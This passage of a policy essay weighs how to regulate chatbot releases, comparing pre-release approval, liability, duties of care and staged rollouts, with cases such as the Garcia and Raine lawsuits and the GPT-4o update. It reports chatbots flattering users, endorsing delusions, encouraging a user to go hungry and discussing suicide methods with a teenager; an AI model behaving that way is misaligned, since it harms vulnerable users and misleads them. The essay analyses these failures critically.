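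The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects this approach. It compares an AI company to a badly secured biology laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 percent over a year. The existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse that risk. The post also argues that because there are only three to ten leading AI developers, each one's added risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. One reader disputed this with an example of three developers, each independently 80 percent likely to cause the disaster.

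The arithmetic supports the reader. The chance that at least one of the three causes a disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If one developer stops, the chance is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. But the example also gives the post's author a better reason to distrust added risk as a measure. The three contributions add up to only 9.6 of the 99.2 points, which leaves out almost all of the danger, because the disaster can occur only once. For harms that people can suffer separately, such as fraud, each company's victims add to the total.

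Comparing a new model with existing ones is also a riskier basis for release when the model's weights are open, because nobody can recall them once they are published. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that such comparisons can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on them. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights because a closed chatbot can already do the same things. If the chatbot's owner found a serious danger a month later and shut it down, the open model would still be available, even though the comparison used to justify its release no longer held.

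A pre-AI baseline avoids most of these problems, but it is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues put the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI at 500 billion dollars, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to 16.6 billion. The FBI figure is a lower bound because it excludes unreported losses, but the gap shows how much the baseline depends on what researchers count. The baseline also becomes more hypothetical each year. By 2030 nobody will be able to observe how people would have looked for medical advice without chatbots.

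Comparing a model with its rivals is a good way to judge how much difference one company would make by holding back. If a dozen similar chatbots are on the market, withdrawing one may protect very few people. But a regulator can restrict all twelve, so its relevant comparison is with a world that has none of them. The same evidence can therefore justify both one company's release and a limit on the whole industry.

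### The social-media precedent

Even an accurately measured baseline may be a bad standard. If social media already exposes teenagers to material that encourages self-harm, showing that a chatbot is "no worse than social media" does little to show that it is safe. Critics also see social media as a warning against regulating too late. Belli argues that governments failed to regulate it before its harms had grown large, and that AI companies now argue, as social networks did, that outsiders should trust the companies' research and leave the systems to the people who understand them.

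The networks also made their own effects harder to measure. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Partly for this reason, the amount of harm social media does is still disputed, so anyone who uses it as a baseline for chatbots is relying on something outsiders have never been able to measure properly.

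Chatbots may be even harder to study than social networks. Researchers could collect public posts and see what a network recommended, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli notes that outsiders may have to ask users to donate their records.

The analogy with social media is imperfect because much of the harm there comes from other people, through bullying or the pressure to compare oneself with them, while a chatbot's user is talking only to the chatbot. A chatbot may also replace something worse. A teenager who leaves a forum that encourages self-harm for a chatbot that declines to discuss methods is probably safer, and would go back to the forum if a rule kept them from using the chatbot.

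That is a fair reason to count what the chatbot replaces, but the forum isn't a suitable standard for everyone else. Many users would never have visited it, and for them a chatbot only slightly safer than the forum is a new danger. But a strict limit for chatbots alone would favour social media and search engines, much as the Delaney Clause favoured older pesticides. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting one limit for each kind of harm, such as encouraging a child to self-harm, and applying it to every product that reaches children.

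## Approval before release or liability after it

A limit on harm has little effect until somebody has to show whether a chatbot meets it. Under pre-release approval, a developer must satisfy a public authority before offering the product. Under liability, the developer decides for itself whether to release the product, and pays afterwards if a court holds it responsible for harm. Medicines and airliners need approval, but most other products, from ladders to word processors, can be sold without it, and their makers can be held liable in court.

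### The case for making developers prove safety

Barrett and Hendrix (2023), in *Safeguarding AI*, a report from New York University's business school, argued that companies shouldn't release generative AI systems until the systems are "proven safe and effective for their intended use". They wanted companies to test mainly in the laboratory, keep monitoring models after release and withdraw a model if serious new dangers appeared.

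Supporters of requiring proof before release argue that the developer can produce evidence of safety more easily than anyone else, because it trained the model, ran the tests and holds the records of use. It also collects the revenue, while other people bear some of the harm. A product with a billion users can hurt many people before anyone knows how many have been hurt, and nobody can recall published weights. Societies already demand proof from companies that sell medicines and aircraft for much the same reasons, so supporters conclude that they should demand it from AI developers too.

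The point about knowledge is largely right. Barrett and Hendrix complain that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, kept details of GPT-4 secret, and critics can hardly prove a model dangerous if they aren't allowed to examine it. But although developers know more than outsiders, their knowledge is limited too. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra gave little warning of how the next Astra would behave. Developers should still gather the evidence, but it may be poor, and they have a financial motive to make poor evidence look good. Drug companies have the same motive, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses trial designs beforehand, inspects trial sites and reanalyses the data. An AI authority would need similar powers.

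The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in most of the misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked. The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be, is a separate matter. A regulator can put the burden on the developer and ask only for good evidence that benefits exceed harms. The arguments from knowledge, profit and scale support giving developers the burden, but they don't support a zero-failure standard, which no developer could meet.

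### What drug approval asks for

The US Congress first required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe in 1938, after a liquid remedy made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. In 1962 it also required them to show that the medicines worked. A company now tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a small group of people, then on larger groups, with a few hundred to a few thousand patients in the last round. The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a specific condition. A chemotherapy drug that makes patients very ill can be approved for cancer, because untreated cancer is worse, but it would not be approved for headaches.

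*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, treats drug approval as an example of the precautionary principle. Under this principle, uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm justifies strict control over a technology's release. The paper notes that monitoring continues after approval because nobody can anticipate every effect. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the 3/n rule shows only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

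Regulators approve a medicine for a named condition, but one person may use a chatbot for help with homework, a divorce and chest pain, and the balance of benefit and risk differs each time. Doctors can prescribe a medicine for a use the FDA hasn't approved, but they are trained to judge whether it suits the patient. If a regulator approved a chatbot only for homework, people would still ask it about chest pain directly, and the company would have to block those questions or answer them without approval.

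In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether FDA-style approval would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find that it fits advanced AI badly in several ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product. Some possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to put sensible probabilities on them. Harm can spread beyond the people who use a system, and responsibility is divided among the firms that train a model, adapt it and build products on it.

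Generative AI is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because a model's behaviour can change with the instructions a company gives it. Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about suicide much better with the consumer site's instructions than without them. A licence for "Fable 5.1" would cover both set-ups, although a cautious regulator might approve one and refuse the other.

Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of the obstacles to approval. AEI prefers rules for particular applications over general ones. A chatbot regulated this way would be much more like a medicine. A company selling one to hospitals for sorting emergency patients could run a proper trial, because the chatbot would have a defined purpose. General chatbots might need approval only for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological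 weapons.

Regulators can also adapt approval to products that change. The FDA lets makers of AI-based medical devices get a plan for future updates approved with the device, so they don't have to apply again for each change the plan covers. That would suit a product updated every ten weeks better than a full review of each version. It wouldn't help much when a new version behaves in ways the plan didn't cover, as GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did.

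### Why aircraft are easier to certify

Aviation authorities expect the maker of a large airliner to show that its systems will fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so makers can't show this with test flights. Instead, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

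A language model has no parts whose known failure rates combine like this. A disguised request that gets past the model's filter may well get past the model too, so a company that treats them as two layers of protection and multiplies their failure rates may underestimate the risk. If each layer fails once in a thousand requests and the failures always coincide, the pair fails once in a thousand requests, while multiplying the rates gives once in a million.

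Aircraft certification also depends on people checking the assumptions. The Boeing 737 MAX had a control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the certification work to Boeing. An authority with the power to refuse approval can still rely on the company's account of its own product, and an AI authority short of engineers would be in a worse position than the FAA. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, but once they accepted that it was dangerous, they grounded it worldwide within days.

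### The cost of delay

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale elsewhere. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects after their mothers took it, but few of them were American. Kelsey deserved the medal President Kennedy gave her. But other patients have died waiting for drugs that later turned out to work, and their families often never learned that a drug might have helped. Officials are more likely to face a hearing for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

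Suppose ten medical chatbots are ready for release. Eight would each prevent 100 deaths a year. The other two would each cause 300 deaths in their first year, after which their makers would notice the harm and withdraw them. A review catches both harmful ones but wrongly rejects one good one. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and the table covers only the first year.

| Rule | Deaths caused by bad chatbots | Deaths that good chatbots would have prevented | Total |
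|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Six-month review | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Twelve-month review | 0 | 800 | 800 |

With a six-month review, seven good chatbots are in use for half the year and prevent 350 deaths instead of 800. The review is worth having if it takes less than about eight and a half months. The families of the 600 people killed by chatbots could find out what had happened and sue, but nobody could identify the 450 people who would have lived without the review.

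The result depends heavily on how quickly people notice a bad chatbot. If the two bad ones were withdrawn after a month, they would cause 50 deaths instead of 600, and even the six-month review would do far more harm than good. If one of the ten could help somebody kill thousands, a year's delay would do little harm by comparison. The harm from delay is therefore a strong argument against review when faults show up early and a company can fix them, but a weak one when the risk is a disaster nobody can reverse.

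Estimates of the harm from delay should also account for existing tools, since someone waiting for a new chatbot can usually keep using the old one. If the old one already prevents 90 of the 100 deaths the new one would prevent in a year, delaying the new one for a year results in ten additional deaths, not 100. Delay therefore does the most harm when it holds up the first useful product in a field. Defenders of release often say that a new model adds little harm beyond what existing tools do, and they should likewise count only the benefits it adds.

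The losses are sometimes visible, and people who know what they are missing can put pressure on a regulator, unlike a patient who has never heard of the product. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval. Biologists who complained about Fable 5's filters got a similar result from Anthropic within months.

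Requiring approval before release could also give companies and governments sole use of the best systems while the public waits. A developer could use an unapproved model to write software or design its successor, and the officials who tested it would learn what it could do. Outsiders would have weaker tools for defending themselves and know less about the threats they faced. A head start of a few weeks probably matters little, but a year could matter a great deal because models are improving so fast. A rule that covered only public release would make the problem worse, because a company could avoid review by keeping its best model for itself. Early release also gives the model to criminals, however, so these concerns don't justify releasing every model to everyone at once.

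### When liability works better

With liability, nobody has to wait. The company decides when its product is ready and pays if it was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness that resembles the calculation of expected harm. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A company that could prevent a one in 100 chance of a 10 million dollar loss by spending 20,000 dollars should spend it, because the expected loss is 100,000 dollars.

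The threat of paying damages deters harm only under certain conditions, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability with rules imposed beforehand by asking whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

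Companies usually know more than officials about how their chatbots fail in ordinary use, which favours liability. The government may know more about the risk of biological weapons, since it has classified information about what attackers are missing. Liability is also cheaper to run for most products, because a regulator has to review the safe ones along with the dangerous ones while courts act only after something has gone wrong, although a single lawsuit can be very expensive.

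Ability to pay is a serious problem. Suppose a safeguard costs 500,000 dollars and removes a 1 percent chance of 100 million dollars in harm. It is worth buying, because the expected harm is a million dollars. But if the company has only 20 million dollars and the victims have an even chance of winning, it expects to pay

0.01 × 0.5 × $20 million = $100,000

and saves 400,000 dollars by leaving the danger in place.

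Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than 50 million dollars and an opening bid of 20 million from Disney in a planned auction. The company blamed high development costs, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also cites its legal troubles. In a bankruptcy, people with unpaid injury claims usually have to share what remains with other creditors. Legislators can make payment more likely by requiring companies to carry insurance, but no insurer could cover a disaster that killed a large part of a city.

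Many victims would never sue. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has suffered a real loss but has little to gain in court. Somebody cheated by a fake bank message can't tell which chatbot wrote it, if any did. Even when the harm is a death and the family has the conversations, proving the cause is hard. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of suicide among a group of users by 20 percent. Out of every 120 deaths, 20 wouldn't have happened without it, so the chance that it made the difference in any one case is one in six. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On those statistics alone, every family would lose, so each would need evidence in the conversations that tied the chatbot to that particular death.

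Shavell concluded that neither safety rules set beforehand nor liability for harm afterward is enough alone, and that the best policy usually combines them. For chatbots, the case for rules beforehand is strongest where the harm could exceed the company's assets or is spread thinly over many people. Liability works well where the harm is serious, the victim can be identified, and the victim's conversations survive as evidence.

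### What a court asks about a product

American product liability law does not require perfect safety. In many states, a product has a design defect if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable danger, even if the design was sound.

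Courts recognise that some useful products can't be made fully safe. The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but protected people from a disease that was nearly always fatal. Under a widely cited statement of the law from 1965, such a product isn't defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Chatbot companies could make the same argument, since nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer.

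Under a liability system, companies would escape responsibility only for harm they couldn't reasonably have avoided. For example, a company that built a companion app on a model like Fable 5.1 and left out the safety instructions couldn't have eliminated failures in long conversations about suicide. But a family's lawyer could point out that adding a page of text might have made those failures much rarer. The legal test compares the product with a better one that was feasible at the time, so it becomes stricter as safeguards improve. That seems better than the Delaney Clause, which became stricter as laboratories learned to detect smaller traces of carcinogens.

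Plaintiffs also have to show that product liability law applies to chatbots, because courts have traditionally not treated the ideas in a book as a product. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive settles this by covering software. It also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

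### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that the company had designed the app in ways that made children dependent on it. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

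In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the facts alleged are true, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that point, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and Conway's view that a chatbot can be a product doesn't bind other courts.

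Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch the model sooner. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death, argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side's account is a court finding.

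Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer later. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That acknowledgment is relevant to whether the company could foresee this kind of failure, though it doesn't show what happened to Adam.

More families have sued since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. The number of suits is a poor guide to how many deaths chatbots have caused. Lawsuits can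 make companies hand over internal documents that might otherwise stay private, but a settlement can end that process before the public learns much.

### A duty of care for chatbots

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts already apply one to many businesses after an injury. Legislators can also write one into a statute and require companies to show in advance how they are meeting it. This approach falls somewhere between approval and liability.

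Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes such a duty for chatbots that children use. Companies would have to evaluate the risks to minors, publish the results and build precautions into the design. The advocacy group says no federal law specifically requires this testing, although 86 percent of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI. It also argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards, and that teenagers may move to apps with fewer of them.

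Its main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, rated the service an "unacceptable risk" in October, partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix this before release. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already testing its models on suicide and self-harm, so the duty would have made more difference by requiring it to act on the results. The effect would then depend largely on what counted as "reasonable", which courts often take years to settle.

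### The dispute in Washington

In September 2026 the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a draft that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The government could also block certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

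A power to block is weaker than pre-release approval. If officials are busy, short of staff or undecided, a company can release its model under a blocking system but not under an approval system. The government would also have to find the danger, though the power to demand proof would shift some of that work back to the company. Because the draft is about catastrophes, it would do little for families like the Garcias and the Raines.

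Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several plans from other members of Congress, none of which had enough support to pass.

| Proposal | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (draft) | Duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophe; government power to block some models |
| Warner | 45 days of government access before release |
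| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks; no state laws on AI development for three years |
| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models; Homeland Security could order shutdowns |

The penalties matter as much as the duties. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the minimum fine under Josh Hawley's bill at a million dollars a day. That would ruin a small company, but a full year of it would cost OpenAI about 0.03 percent of the 1.4 trillion dollar valuation at which it was reportedly seeking new funding. Jay Obernolte's broader draft, published in June as *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), defines acceptable protection against catastrophe partly by a model's anticipated benefits. Drug regulators also weigh benefits, but they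 have a named disease and trial results to judge by, whereas a developer could promise almost any benefit from a general-purpose model.

Safety and consumer groups wanted more. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They objected mainly to companies writing the rules for their own products, and they didn't ask for zero failures.

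The Republican leadership mostly disagreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over the companies. Existing law lets prosecutors and consumer agencies act after harm occurs, but generally doesn't let them stop a release they think is dangerous.

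The prospects for a law worsened on 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill and that their committee would not act before the November election. The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

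Its 45 days would have been nearly two-thirds of the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and its successor. The real delay could be shorter if the government tested a model while the company was finishing its own checks. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that a separate bill, which Warner introduced in July, would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. An executive order had already set up a voluntary review, but in August Warner and four Democratic colleagues called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Opaque standards are bad for developers as well as the public, because a company has trouble preparing for a test when it doesn't know the pass mark.

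Also on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. If companies follow it, outsiders will see more than before. But an injured person can't enforce a moral obligation, and a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

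Democrats returned to both approaches in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and that Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry but objects to leaving state laws in place beside it, calling a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

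Meeting a different test in each of fifty states would be costly for companies, especially small ones. So far state laws differ less than that, since New York adopted California's definition of a catastrophe. States can also try out rules while Congress argues, and Carpenter and Ezell think regulators need that kind of experience. The objection to state rules would be stronger if Congress were offering a strong national standard in their place.

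None of the proposals in the table had become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Democrats will then control Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they see the rapid growth of AI as a reason to act. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

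### Whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits

If Congress creates some form of approval, it will have to decide whether people can still sue an approved company. American law treats medical devices and drugs differently on this question. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its design. A year later it held that approval of a drug's label doesn't stop an injured patient from suing over inadequate warnings.

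Developers can reasonably argue that a jury shouldn't punish them for a design the government examined and accepted, but the strength of that argument depends on how closely the government looked. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and its wording could determine whether injured people can still sue under state law, as the Raines did. For chatbots, the rule for drug labels seems safer than the rule for devices. A review for biological weapons risks might never cover how a chatbot talks to a lonely 14-year-old, and passing it shouldn't take away that child's parents' right to sue.

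## Releasing a model in stages

Approval and liability both treat release as a single event. A company can also release a model over weeks or months, starting with a few people and adding more if the results are good. This approach assumes that the model has faults nobody has found yet, and is meant to keep them from reaching everyone at once.

### How a staged release works

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It picks 500 pharmacists as its first users because they are likely to notice a wrong dose. They can ask about doses but can't connect the chatbot to patients' records. The company measures how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose and how often it refuses a reasonable question. Before it sees any results, it writes down how good they must be for the next group to get access. It also keeps the old version running so it can switch everyone back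 within hours.

The written condition is the easiest part to skip, because a company that wants to launch can nearly always find a reason to call mixed results good enough. The size of the stage matters too. If 500 pharmacists each ask 20 questions and none of the 10,000 answers contains a wrong dose, we can conclude only that the error rate is probably below one in 3,300, by the 3/n rule. That result might justify a larger trial, but not a launch to a billion people.

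Companies can widen access in several ways, sometimes using more than one at once.

| What the company widens | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | GPT-2, from the smallest version to the largest | A small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous |
| Group of users | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | The first users may be unlike later ones |
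| Features | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different filters | People may get round the filters |
| Countries | Mythos 5 in June 2026, restored to some American organisations first | Nationality is a poor guide to intentions, and online harm crosses borders |

When a company launches a product in full and repairs it later, as Meta did with its public demo of Galactica, everyone who wants the product is exposed to a fault until the company fixes it. Some gradual rollouts have nothing to do with safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity.

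### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

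Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI hoped experience with each size would help it judge the next. Meanwhile, it gave four research groups early access to larger versions, under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed fake news stories written by GPT-2. The researchers picked the most readable stories from each version. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 percent of the time, similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. In a second study, the researchers did not pick stories by hand, and credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This suggested that publishing the full model would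 add fairly little to the danger, which was useful evidence for the last decision.

A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of the model on public websites and anonymous forums, and found people discussing it but no direct evidence of anyone doing it. Those people seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring would probably miss governments and skilled criminals.

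OpenAI also built a detector that could identify text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy. The test used equal amounts of human and machine writing, so the figure makes the detector seem more reliable than it would be where machine writing is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 posts written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be false positives.

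Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the decision the "opposite of open". An open letter in the magazine The Gradient compared the model to Photoshop, which had done society little harm because everybody knew pictures could be faked. On this view, wide release itself protects people, because they learn to distrust what they know a machine can produce.

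Outsiders also made the delay less effective. In August 2019, a group from Brown University published a similar model after spending about $50,000 on computing, and OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable.

The widespread misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never happened, so the critics were mostly right about this model. But OpenAI could not have known that in February, and nine months was a short time to wait to find out. Because the danger turned out to be small, the case can't show that staging prevents harm. It is better evidence that staging can produce research that would otherwise have come after the release, or not at all.

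### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI now defends a broader policy it calls iterative deployment: releasing successive systems to the public and correcting them as real use reveals problems. Any one system may go to everybody at once, but the public gets stronger systems gradually. OpenAI argues that laboratory tests miss the ways people really use a product, that developers can learn a lot from small failures that do little harm, and that society needs time to adapt. On this view, releasing early is safer than waiting and then releasing something much more powerful.

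There is good evidence that tests miss real uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. It could hardly have discovered that without users. Yet users also find faults that a company could have looked for itself, such as Bing's trouble with long conversations. A company can therefore justify learning from the public about uses nobody expected, but not skipping an obvious test.

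Whether failures are a cheap way to learn depends on how bad they are and how many of them anybody notices. Let p be the chance that one use of a system goes wrong, and d the chance that the company finds out when it does. By the 3/n rule, the company is 95 percent likely to have noticed at least one failure after about n = 3/(pd) uses, by which point the expected number of failures is

n × p ≈ 3/d

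If the company notices every failure, a stage large enough to be fairly sure of revealing a fault will involve about three failures, however rare the fault is. Without stages, even a one in a million fault could cause a thousand failures a day on a very large service, so staging can prevent a great deal of harm. But if the company notices only one failure in a hundred, a stage large enough to reveal the fault with the same confidence will involve about 300 failures.

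Finding a fault is worth three bad recipes, but not three people being persuaded to stop taking their medicine. If the failure is a biological attack that kills thousands, a company can't plan to learn from even one. The case for releasing a model in stages also fails when a company can't undo the release, as with open weights.

Time to adapt helps most when people have something specific to do with it. The maintainers of a web browser can use an extra month to fix security flaws before attackers find them. A voter who hears that chatbots sometimes make mistakes has much less guidance on what to do. Attackers get the same extra month if the release is public, so this premise is a stronger argument for giving defenders access first than for giving it to everyone. If developers replace their models every ten weeks, people may also be adapting to a model they no longer use.

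Even if all three premises hold, the claim that "early is safer than late" depends on the assumption that developers will keep building stronger models whether or not they release the current one. If they do, a longer wait means a bigger jump in capability when the public gets access. A critic who wants companies to slow development as well as release can reject this assumption and add that revenue from early releases pays for the next model.

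### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It wanted the new version to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, it used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, and OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

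The resulting chatbot praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT encouraged a user to go hungry when the user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked it to.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update liked it, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

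The A/B test was a small staged release. It failed because the model's fault was telling people what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI checked for faults by asking whether people liked the responses. In the formula, d was close to zero, so giving the update to ten times as many people would just have produced more approving ratings.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after it released the update, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

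That is fast for a product of this size, but many people were exposed to the update in the meantime. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the company didn't say how many of them had used the update. Restoring the old version did nothing for anyone who had already quit a job or broken off contact with their family with the update's encouragement. Nobody has counted such cases, and someone who felt supported by a bad reply would have had little reason to report it.

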